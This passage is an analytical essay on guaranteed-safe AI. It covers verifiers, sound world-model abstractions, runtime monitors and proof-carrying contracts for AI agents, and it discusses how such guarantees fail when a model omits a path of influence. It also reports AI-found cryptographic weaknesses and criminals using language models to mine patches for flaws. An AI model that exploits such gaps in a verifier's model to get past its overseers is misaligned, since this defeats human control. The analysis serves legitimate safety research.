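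In Savage's ideal, a person's probabilities and values already take account of everything the decision table leaves out, so a more detailed table would never change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects this ideal and treats such changes as normal. It recommends enlarging small worlds over time and accepting that further thought may overturn a decision. Engineers would do well to treat certificates the same way, because a proof that succeeds in a small model can fail in a larger one.

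### Possibilities nobody has listed

Joyce's averages require some idea of what the missing details are. Decision theorists call it **unawareness** when people have not thought of a possibility, and so have not given it even a low probability.

*A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) argues that unforeseen events can make it rational to refuse both sides of a bet, because something unexpected could make either side turn out badly. It proposes assuming that an unforeseen event would have the same consequences as a similar foreseen one, which in practice means raising the probabilities of foreseen events. For example, engineers who can think of causes that give a 1 per cent chance of an overload might use 2 per cent to allow for causes they have missed. That would help with unexpected causes of a familiar harm, but not with a harm unlike any they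 had foreseen.

Another theory describes what people should do once they become aware of a new possibility. Karni and Vierø's rule, **reverse Bayesianism**, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If E and F are two of them, π₀ gives the old probabilities and π₁ gives the new ones, then

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

Suppose engineers investigating an overload think there is a 60 per cent chance that cold weather caused it, a 30 per cent chance that a faulty meter did and a 10 per cent chance that a local event did. Somebody then suggests a cheap midnight rate as another possible cause, and the engineers give it 20 per cent. They reduce the other three by the same proportion, to 48, 24 and 8 per cent, so cold weather is still twice as likely as a faulty meter. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends this rule to cases in which people also learn something new about the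 old possibilities, which can change their ratios.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. It also applies only after somebody has thought of that possibility, so engineers can use it to help revise a model but not to decide whether the current one is complete.

### When an abstraction is sound

Dalrymple and colleagues put the idea of a sound over-approximation into a formula. Let f describe how the real world moves from one state to the next, let g describe how the model does, and let a translate real states into model states. The model is a sound abstraction if

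f ; a ⪯ a ; g

The semicolon means "and then". The formula requires the model to allow every move the real world can make, once a has translated the states before and after the move. Dalrymple and colleagues' version covers probabilities, but a version with only possible and impossible moves is enough to show how the requirement works.

Suppose the model of a power line has three states: low load, high load and overloaded. The model does not include the electricity rate.

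| Real state | Real next states | Next states in the model | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, standard rate | low or high | low or high | yes |
| High, standard rate | low | low or high | yes |
| Overloaded, standard rate | high | high | yes |
| High, cheap rate | overloaded | low or high | no |

In the model, a line that starts with a low or high load never becomes overloaded, so the verifier approves the schedule. This is correct as long as the standard rate applies. The model also allows a high load to stay high, which never happens in reality, but this extra caution is harmless. Under the cheap rate, however, the load can change in a way the model rules out, so the proof no longer applies to the real line.

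Engineers can repair the model without including the rate by adding a move from high to overloaded with no specified cause. The verifier will then reject any schedule that lets the load become high, but it can still accept one that keeps the load low. Engineers could also add the rate to the model, but they would then need to know when the supplier changes it.

Some omissions are harmless under this condition. If the cheap rate only made the load go from low to high more often, the proof would still hold, because the model already allows that move. But in a model with probabilities, the same change would matter if it pushed the chance of a high load outside the range the model allows.

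For models based on the laws of physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification also require the system to stay within conditions where those laws are known to be accurate. The charging engineers could require every schedule to keep the load within the range in their records. The verifier could then enforce part of the model boundary, but only for variables in the model.

### When people may do anything

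The safest way to model people is to let them do anything physically possible. This gives a sound over-approximation, but it can be useless for choosing a schedule. Suppose the neighbours' fuses would allow them to draw 20 MW in total. The line could then be overloaded even if the fleet charged no cars, so no schedule could pass.

Robotics researchers call a similar difficulty the **freezing-robot problem**. Suppose a robot is approaching a person in the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide. If the person can walk at 1.5 metres per second in any direction, they could be anywhere across the corridor one second later. If the robot needs more than a second to pass, it cannot prove any route safe, so it stops, and in a crowd it may never move.

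Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in 2010 that better predictions of each person's path would not solve this problem on their own. People in crowds make room for each other, but the robot's planner treated their paths as independent of the robot's. The planner could find a way through if its model included the robot's influence on people. Leaving out this influence made the planner too cautious rather than unsafe. But the larger model assumes that people will step aside, and someone looking at a phone may not.

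Ciliberto and colleagues discuss the same trade-off for AI agents. If the model covers everything any agent could do, the checker may be unable to approve any action, so they prefer to use a sandbox to restrict what the agent can reach. The engineers can't restrict the neighbours this way, but they could install a relay that disconnects the chargers whenever the line reaches its limit. The proof would then need to assume only that the relay works and that the neighbours never exceed 10 MW by themselves.

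Developers of driverless cars take a middle course by assuming that other drivers behave in ways that are reasonably foreseeable. **Responsibility-Sensitive Safety** (RSS), which engineers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, includes a formula for the gap a car should leave behind the car in front:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the gap depends heavily on B.

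| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| It can stop instantly | 54 m |

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a driverless car does not cause collisions, which is weaker than ensuring that it avoids them all. It does not guarantee that a car following at 29 metres will avoid a crash if the car in front hits a fallen tree and stops almost at once. Allowing for the worst case would require a gap of 54 metres, and in heavy traffic other drivers would probably pull into it.

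IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from an international engineering association, lists what developers must make assumptions about in common driving situations, such as other vehicles' maximum speed and braking, but does not set their values. The list makes it easier for outsiders to see and dispute a company's assumptions. But values taken from ordinary traffic records may become inaccurate as drivers get used to driverless cars.

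Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can mix strict and loose models within one system, for example by modeling a sensor rigorously and allowing much more uncertainty about people. This is sensible, but the guarantee for the whole system can still depend on the weakest assumption about people.

### How assumptions fare in practice

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers about cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery. They found 423 assumptions supporting 321 guarantees, and they describe the connection between the two with a formula:

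(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Suppose a model m, built with data x, satisfies a proved guarantee Ĝ, and assumption A holds for u, the way the model and reality fit together. Then the real system w satisfies the real guarantee G in its environment e. This is close to Jackson and Zave's scheme, where A corresponds to their domain assumptions.

Assumptions about the model itself were the most common. Papers often described assumptions about sensors and perception too vaguely and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often depended on the system starting in a suitable state.

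The survey is less informative about human responses because Li and colleagues excluded research on how people interact with these systems. They also excluded untestable assumptions such as "the environment behaves reasonably". These exclusions were a practical way to limit the survey, but they removed many of the assumptions most likely to conceal an omitted path.

In a study published in 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for false assumptions in three formally verified systems that coordinate data across several computers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and network, three in specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered. In one system, the proof assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice, but the system used a type of connection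 that allows duplicates.

These results are good evidence that proofs work within the model boundary, and that engineers should look for mistakes just outside it. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these connections that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Testing how an electricity supplier will respond to a schedule is much harder, because nobody can run the supplier thousands of times.

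Ciliberto and colleagues' October 2026 paper on proof-carrying contracts separates compliance from safety. The AI agent must prove that each action keeps a digital record s within the contract, a condition written C(s), and a program checks the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues need two more conditions to conclude that the real world w is safe.

**Fidelity** means that the record correctly describes the world when the contract starts and continues to do so. **Adequacy** means that a correct record which satisfies the contract is enough for safety:

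ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

where ρ(w, s) means that s correctly describes w. If both conditions hold, and the checker and the software around it work as assumed, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the world stays safe for as long as the contract is active.

The charging schedule can fail on either condition. If the record includes the neighbours' draw of 6 MW, the cheap rate makes the record false, and fidelity fails. If the record contains only the fleet's own load, it remains true, but 3.5 MW is no longer low enough to protect the line, and adequacy fails. Engineers can achieve fidelity more easily by recording past events. For example, "The supplier reported a standard rate at noon" stays true after the rate changes, but it is much less useful for deciding what will be safe at midnight.

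Ciliberto and colleagues also propose recording who is responsible for each remaining assumption. The network operator might be responsible for the line's limit and the supplier for its rate. Each would then have a reason to give notice before changing something that other people's proofs rely on.

### What runtime monitors can see

Krentsel and colleagues point out that models become outdated as equipment and procedures change. They recommend stating important assumptions explicitly, keeping track of their versions and monitoring them. A **runtime monitor** is a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the world model. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that developers have validated for certain conditions. If visibility gets worse, the car must detect the change and determine how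 it affects safety.

For the charging fleet, a monitor could subtract the fleet's load from the total load on the line to get the neighbours' demand. Suppose that demand normally averages 6 MW, with a standard deviation of 0.15 MW. A rise to 7 MW would be obvious from a single reading. Detecting a rise to 6.1 MW would take about 20 independent readings over five hours, if the test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing the rise.

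Like an experiment on whole markets, this monitor works even if nobody knows what is causing an overload, because any cause has to raise the line's load. Engineers should therefore measure as close to the harm as possible.

But a monitor can respond only to what it measures. The load on the line doesn't show whether a nurse's car is nearly out of charge, and it shows little about the operator's attention until the operator fails to act. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of skill, may have no sensor. Monitors also have to leave enough time for a response. If demand jumps at midnight, the first unusual reading is already an overload, so the chargers have to switch off before the line overheats.

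The response needs a model too. Cruise's car pulled over after detecting a collision, and Waymo's cars waited after detecting uncertainty. If the chargers switch off every night at midnight, the line will be safe, but the nurses may not be able to reach their patients.

### Who decides what to include

Accident researchers tend to start from the harm. In this approach, engineers define the losses they want to prevent, then include as much of the equipment, staff and management as they need to trace how those losses could happen. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The real system can also behave in ways that the designers' assumptions don't cover.

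If the boundary depends on which losses count, it is partly a social choice. The network operator might define the loss as a damaged line, and patients as a missed visit. Each definition leads to a different model, and facts about electricity can't determine which is right. Nancy Leveson similarly notes that what counts as a hazard depends on where engineers draw the system's boundary.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that, ideally, collective deliberation should determine the specification. The same argument applies to the world model. A public meeting could agree to protect patients' visits, but if the engineers had left batteries and patients out of the model, the verifier could not enforce that decision, and the engineers' technical choice would have settled the question without the meeting realizing it.

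People also draw boundaries too narrowly for ordinary reasons. A company pays to study an additional variable, but somebody else may suffer if it leaves the variable out. Kroll and colleagues say that Boeing cited a system's record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence for its use on the 737 MAX, although the two versions of the system differed in important ways. Knowledge can also fail to reach the people who need it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's seals were dangerous. By this account, many disasters involve risks that somebody had already recognised, so a larger model would be of limited use to an organisation that ignores warnings.

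Some boundaries are better than others, even if drawing one is a social choice. People can choose which harms to prevent, but whether a cheap rate will overload the line is a question of fact.

### Tests for a boundary

The simplest test is to calculate how far each fixed quantity would have to move before the proof failed. The neighbours' demand can rise from 6 to 6.5 MW, an increase equal to a seventh of the fleet's load. If the response feeds back on itself, the small-gain calculation lowers this limit to an eighth. Engineers can compare these figures with evidence of how strongly households respond to prices. A quantity that would have to change tenfold needs much less attention.

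Engineers can also apply Joyce's condition by adding one omitted variable at a time and running the verifier again. If a schedule that passed now fails, the old boundary was too narrow. If it still passes after several additions, they have some reason to stop adding variables like the ones they tried, but not other kinds.

A stricter test is whether the model allows every recorded sequence of events, including accidents and near misses. A single recorded step that the model rules out proves it unsound. The Warsaw landing would refute any model in which an aircraft on the ground always compresses both shock absorbers. Old records cannot contain the effects of a new output, so engineers should repeat the test with records from a small trial.

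Developers can check that the model is not too cautious by giving the verifier outputs whose safety they already know. A routine that has worked for years should pass, and a schedule that once overloaded the line should fail. If even doing nothing fails, the model lets people behave in too many ways for its proofs to be useful.

Engineers could estimate how well reviewers notice missing variables, which none of these tests measures, by removing ten important variables from a copy of the model and asking network operators, pricing staff and nurses to look for gaps. Suppose the reviewers find six of the ten, and three real gaps the engineers had not known about. If real gaps are as easy to find as planted ones, the model has about five real gaps, two of which are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because every planted gap is a variable that somebody had already thought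 of.

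## Whether the omitted influence is negligible in narrow technical domains

Some gaps in a world model may remain however many reviewers look for them. Supporters of verified AI outputs argue that this hardly matters in the right domains, because an output's effects outside the model are too small to do harm. Critics reply that such domains are rare, or too narrow to be very useful. AI systems have since produced a very large number of proofs about mathematics and software, so we now have some evidence for testing these arguments.

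### Where supporters expect small effects

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme that Dalrymple began at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), recommends proofs for domains that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids, supply chains, and research and development. She excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their behaviour averages out across many people.

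In a well-understood domain, a fairly simple model can be good enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the hardest part to model was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball. Three extra springs represented the rubber well enough for the robot to beat many human players.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro emphasise design. Omohundro argues that engineers need to verify only the programs they have designed to be verifiable. This is his reply to critics, who sometimes cite the halting problem, the theorem that no program can determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Engineers could also design a system to have fewer paths of influence that the model omits, for example by adding a relay that disconnects the chargers.

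Supporters also count it as an advantage that people can audit an explicit model.

The argument about averages is easy to check. Suppose each home on a grid draws 1 kW on average at a given moment, with a standard deviation of 1 kW. If n homes vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is 1/√n kW. If every pair of homes has a correlation of ρ, it is

√(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)) kW

| Number of homes | Variation if independent | Variation if ρ = 0.01 |
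|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.01 between two homes is too small for anyone to notice, but it stops the variation from falling below 10 per cent, however many homes there are. Averaging cancels out influences peculiar to each household but not those that households share. Prices are shared, so the argument that the omitted influence is negligible is weakest when that influence acts through markets.

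### Objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replies that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own reliable models. Other critics respond that the links between these levels are patchy. Engineers use different simplifications for optical fibres and for friction, and they build in generous margins to suppress effects they can't model. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under high pressure.

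The remark about margins also helps the supporters, since a margin protects against unmodelled effects smaller than the margin. But neither side's view of physics does much to resolve the question of omitted variables, because particle physics doesn't help an engineer who forgets that the electricity supplier may change its rates.

A more serious objection is that proving a program does what its owner wants doesn't prove that it harms nothing else. Developers can already prove, for example, that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a program that behaves as intended might still send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's database server. To rule that out, the developers would need a model of every server the program could reach. So even in pure software, the model can omit a path that runs through a system the developers have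 never heard of.

Dickson and Ammann also disagree about whether anyone can build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine. Dickson doubts it, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would mean simulating a whole body at the molecular level. Ammann proposes asking only whether any protein the DNA encodes could help a virus enter a human cell. Answering that would require modelling how each encoded protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius. If none of the encoded proteins allowed entry, the virus could not infect people.

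This test is a sound over-approximation. It would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is too hard for current methods. Narrowing the question also changes what the model leaves out. A virus that destroyed wheat could pass the test, because the model contains no plants.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their framework, but he does not believe its central claims. He complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. He wants to see a working demonstration. He also thinks runtime monitoring is a good idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

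The point about monitoring is weak, because the guarantee is relative to a model and the monitor checks that model. The complaint about changing domains is harder to answer. Ammann replies that securing critical infrastructure would greatly reduce the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do, and that many narrow applications can add up to a wide one. This is a reasonable argument for the programme's value, but it weakens the claim that the omitted influence is negligible, because many negligible effects can combine into a large one, as with the 50 small charging companies.

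### How the ARIA programme changed direction

The programme itself has moved towards software. The table compares the original plan with Ammann's May 2026 thesis for Dalrymple's programme.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that AI can be useful in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers | Make formal modelling and verification faster and more widely usable, so that society becomes more resilient |
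| First applications | Control of physical systems | Cybersecurity |
| Use of £18 million | Training specialised AI systems | Building tools for modelling and proof |

Dalrymple explained the first changes in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the abilities the specialised systems were supposed to provide. He had already thought he would probably choose none of the teams applying to build those systems. He also wanted results sooner, and software projects give faster feedback than physical ones. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

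According to the 2026 thesis, a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The thesis also cites an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter.

None of these reasons for the change is an admission that omitted influence defeated the original plan. The programme still aims to reach energy, transport and medical devices. Its list of possible applications also includes hospital triage and macroeconomic modelling, where people's responses matter a great deal. For scientific models with uncertain causes, however, proofs may have to establish consistency instead of correctness, according to the thesis. A consistency proof shows that a model does not contradict itself, which is much weaker than showing that it describes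 the world.

### Theorem proving

Mathematics seems to be the domain where the omitted influence is most likely to be negligible. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues said that an AI agent working only with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, would not meaningfully influence the real world.

Two results from 2026 test whether the omitted influence is negligible in narrow technical domains. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude spent 11 days writing the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true because Andrew Wiles had published a 129-page proof in 1995.

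The other result was new. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude completed a formal proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November, after about six weeks. The generalised hypothesis implies the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Members of the Lean community independently compiled the code and confirmed that it passes. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and people had not yet had time to understand it.

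Inside the proof checker, the claim that the omitted influence is negligible holds up well, because the agent submits text and the checker either accepts it or returns an error. The effects began when people announced the results. At almost the same time as the Riemann announcement, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem independently for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript. Nothing in the 17 million lines caused that, and the mathematician would probably have done the same after a false announcement that everyone believed.

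People learned nothing new about whole numbers from the Fermat proof, but they did learn that AI could now formalise the theorem in 11 days. That was the important news for people like Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had started a community project in 2024 to formalise it over several years.

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) provides the best evidence of wider effects, drawing on 268 anonymous responses from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions. DeepTech reports that nearly 70 per cent had become less willing to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the speed of AI progress was reducing their motivation. Among those who used AI in their research, more than half disliked using it, yet over 60 per cent paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17 per cent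 of all respondents spent 200 dollars a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

These figures need some caution. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It recorded intentions, and some respondents will stay. It also came before the Riemann proof and asked about AI in mathematics generally, so the answers could also reflect chatbots, unchecked arguments and fear of losing a race to publish. The survey is good evidence that AI mathematics affects people's plans, but it can't show how much of the effect comes from machine-checked proofs.

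A machine-checked result also depends on how somebody wrote the statement to be checked. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give an example in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). Researchers gave an AI system the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The system translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

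Contradictory environment assumptions would be dangerous in a world model because they would let every charging schedule pass. Experts can guard against this mistake in a famous theorem whose statement is short and has been studied for 167 years. A model of a grid is much longer and less familiar.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some mathematical findings affect people who never see the mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, were unaffected.

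Outsiders can check the Lean proofs but not these findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. They have also restricted access to the research.

The announcements still had large effects. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the US government urged everyone else to move faster too. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

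Prices are harder to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the time of the companies' statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin relies on cryptographic signatures, so the statement could plausibly have affected its price, but a single movement of 3 per cent could have many causes.

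This case makes it easier to separate the effects of publication from those of the mathematics. Governments, companies and traders reacted to the news that weaknesses existed, without knowing what they were. Like the output of an AI system that can only answer or decline, a message with very little information can have large consequences. The news may also have encouraged attackers to search for weaknesses, and they can use the assurance about post-quantum standards to narrow their search.

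Publication was not necessarily a mistake. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other countries' laboratories are making progress too. If someone else would soon have found the same weaknesses, not publishing them would have left everyone less prepared.

The findings also affect what existing proofs guarantee in practice. A verified cryptographic library computes exactly what its algorithm prescribes. Its proofs usually treat the claim that the algorithm is hard to break as an environment assumption, based on decades of failed attacks. If a weakness invalidates that assumption, the proofs about the code remain valid, but the messages are no longer secret.

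### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by running them on large numbers of generated inputs. Such testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs of 16 bytes alone. The proofs cover every input up to a certain size. They total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

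According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 specified places where a test feeds data into a library. It applies to inputs smaller than 64 MB and to a model of one type of processor (RISC-V) running Linux. Within those limits, the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that decodes photographs could meet this specification and still produce the wrong picture.

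The proofs concern the compiled code that a processor runs. This avoids a common weakness, which is that AI systems often write their own description of a program and then prove things about the description. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude had to model Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with the real program. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

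The 123 libraries partly meet Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration. They show that AI can produce guarantees for useful software on a scale impractical for human experts. They do not show whether engineers can get similar guarantees for a system that includes people.

A proof that a library cannot crash probably has little influence beyond the software, because nobody has to do anything in response. Some developers might drop other protections, such as isolating the library from the rest of a system, but most would change nothing. Claude also found bugs in these libraries that had gone undetected for years. Serious bugs do require a response, since developers have to fix each one and everyone who uses the library then has to install the fix.

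### Outages and the rush to install repairs

A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to AI-assisted security work. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and authorities had urged organisations to update quickly. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani of the Associated Press report that this security work led to some limited outages and delays. They do not report that formal verification was used to find the PHP flaws.

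Only one of the prominent outages is directly linked to the repairs. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. The NSA said its internal network went offline during scheduled maintenance. The other organisations gave different explanations.

| Organisation | Explanation for the outage |
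|---|---|
| Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected its hardware |
| Apple | An internal update |

Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence that the disruptions were connected or resulted from a cyberattack. It would therefore be wrong to blame the whole series on AI's discoveries, but the NSA outage and the smaller delays show how a correct AI finding can lead to disruption. An agency issues an alert about the finding, thousands of organisations change their systems in a hurry, and some of those systems fail to restart.

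Verifying the repair to PHP would not remove the influence of omitted variables. A proof might show that the corrected version has no memory errors, but whether an old server restarts depends on its settings and the other programs it runs.

Releasing a security patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Google has reported that criminals use language models to identify these flaws by studying patches, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Organisations that wait to install a patch can therefore be in more danger after its release than before, while those that install it immediately risk an outage.

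### Controlling an electricity grid

Grid control lies between software and the domains that Ammann excludes, because engineers have good models of currents and voltages but weaker models of prices and operators' behavior.

Even a system's physical behaviour can be hard to verify when a neural network controls it. The 2026 thesis for Dalrymple's programme says that finding a conventional proof that such a controller keeps a grid stable may be impractical. It recommends certificates that an AI system can search for and a simple program can check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero when the system is in its desired state and falls at every step until the system reaches that state.

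Suppose a grid's frequency differs from its target by x, and the controller reduces the difference to 0.5x at each step. The function V = x² then falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that the difference approaches zero. Suppose the controller's actions also affect the price of electricity, and batteries and heaters in homes respond automatically to that price. Their response adds −kx to the difference, which becomes (0.5 − k)x.

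| k | Difference at the next step | V is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.7x | 0.49 |
| 1.6 | −1.1x | 1.21 |

A moderate response helps the controller. At k = 1.6, the homes overcorrect, and the frequency swings back and forth across the target by a growing amount, despite the certificate for k = 0.

Engineers need only an upper bound on k, as with the small-gain theorem, because the same function V proves stability for every value from 0 to 1.2. This supports Ammann's view that a model can be useful without being exact. But k depends on how many homes have automatic devices, so a bound that holds this year may not hold in five years.

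Supporters also suggest pairing an advanced controller with a simpler backup. At each step, the verifier checks only that the backup could still return the grid to safety, which means looking about two steps ahead. This works well for loads that a switch can disconnect, but less well for human operators, because someone who has stopped watching the grid can't regain the habit in two steps.

Whether the omitted influence is negligible depends as much on the length of time a proof covers as on the technical domain. Over a few seconds, tariffs and working habits hardly change, so a controller that balances supply and demand can safely treat them as fixed. But a charging schedule that runs every night for a year gives suppliers, households and operators time to respond.

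### What makes an output's influence small or large

An output's domain is a poor guide to how far its effects will spread. In mathematics, for example, an output might be a computer-checked proof of a theorem that people had accepted for decades, or it might reveal a weakness that makes companies replace their encryption early. Other features of an output explain this difference better.

| Output | Who acts on it | New information | Effect on prices | Can people withdraw it? |
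|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat proof | A few mathematicians | About AI, not about numbers | Unlikely | The file, but not the news |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Anyone who runs affected systems | Yes | Markets reacted to the warnings | No |
| No-crash proofs | Hardly anyone has to | Yes, but reassuring | Unlikely | Mostly |
| PHP flaws | Website operators worldwide | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Nightly charging schedule | Suppliers, operators and households | Only at first | Likely | Yes, but not people's new habits |

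The number of people who act matters most when they act at once. If 1,000 organisations install a repair and 1 per cent of them have an outage, there will be about ten outages. If the installations are spread over 100 weeks, there will be about one outage every ten weeks, and the same specialists can deal with each in turn. If everyone installs the repair in the same week, about ten organisations will need help at the same time. An urgent alert causes this kind of clustering, although each organisation's own risk of an outage is the same.

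Novelty matters because people can learn the effects of familiar outputs from past records. After a year of similar schedules, the charging company can see how its neighbours respond. Nobody has comparable records for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A familiar type of output can still be new in scale, as when a company with 10 cars expands to 500.

An output can affect people who have never heard of it by changing prices. An output that changes no one's costs or income can't affect them this way, though it can still do so through news or fear.

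Withdrawing an output limits the damage only if somebody notices the harm in time. If the line overheats tonight, for example, engineers can cancel tomorrow night's charging schedule. But withdrawing an output that reveals a flaw doesn't help once attackers have learned of it, so engineers have to consider its effects before anyone outside sees it.
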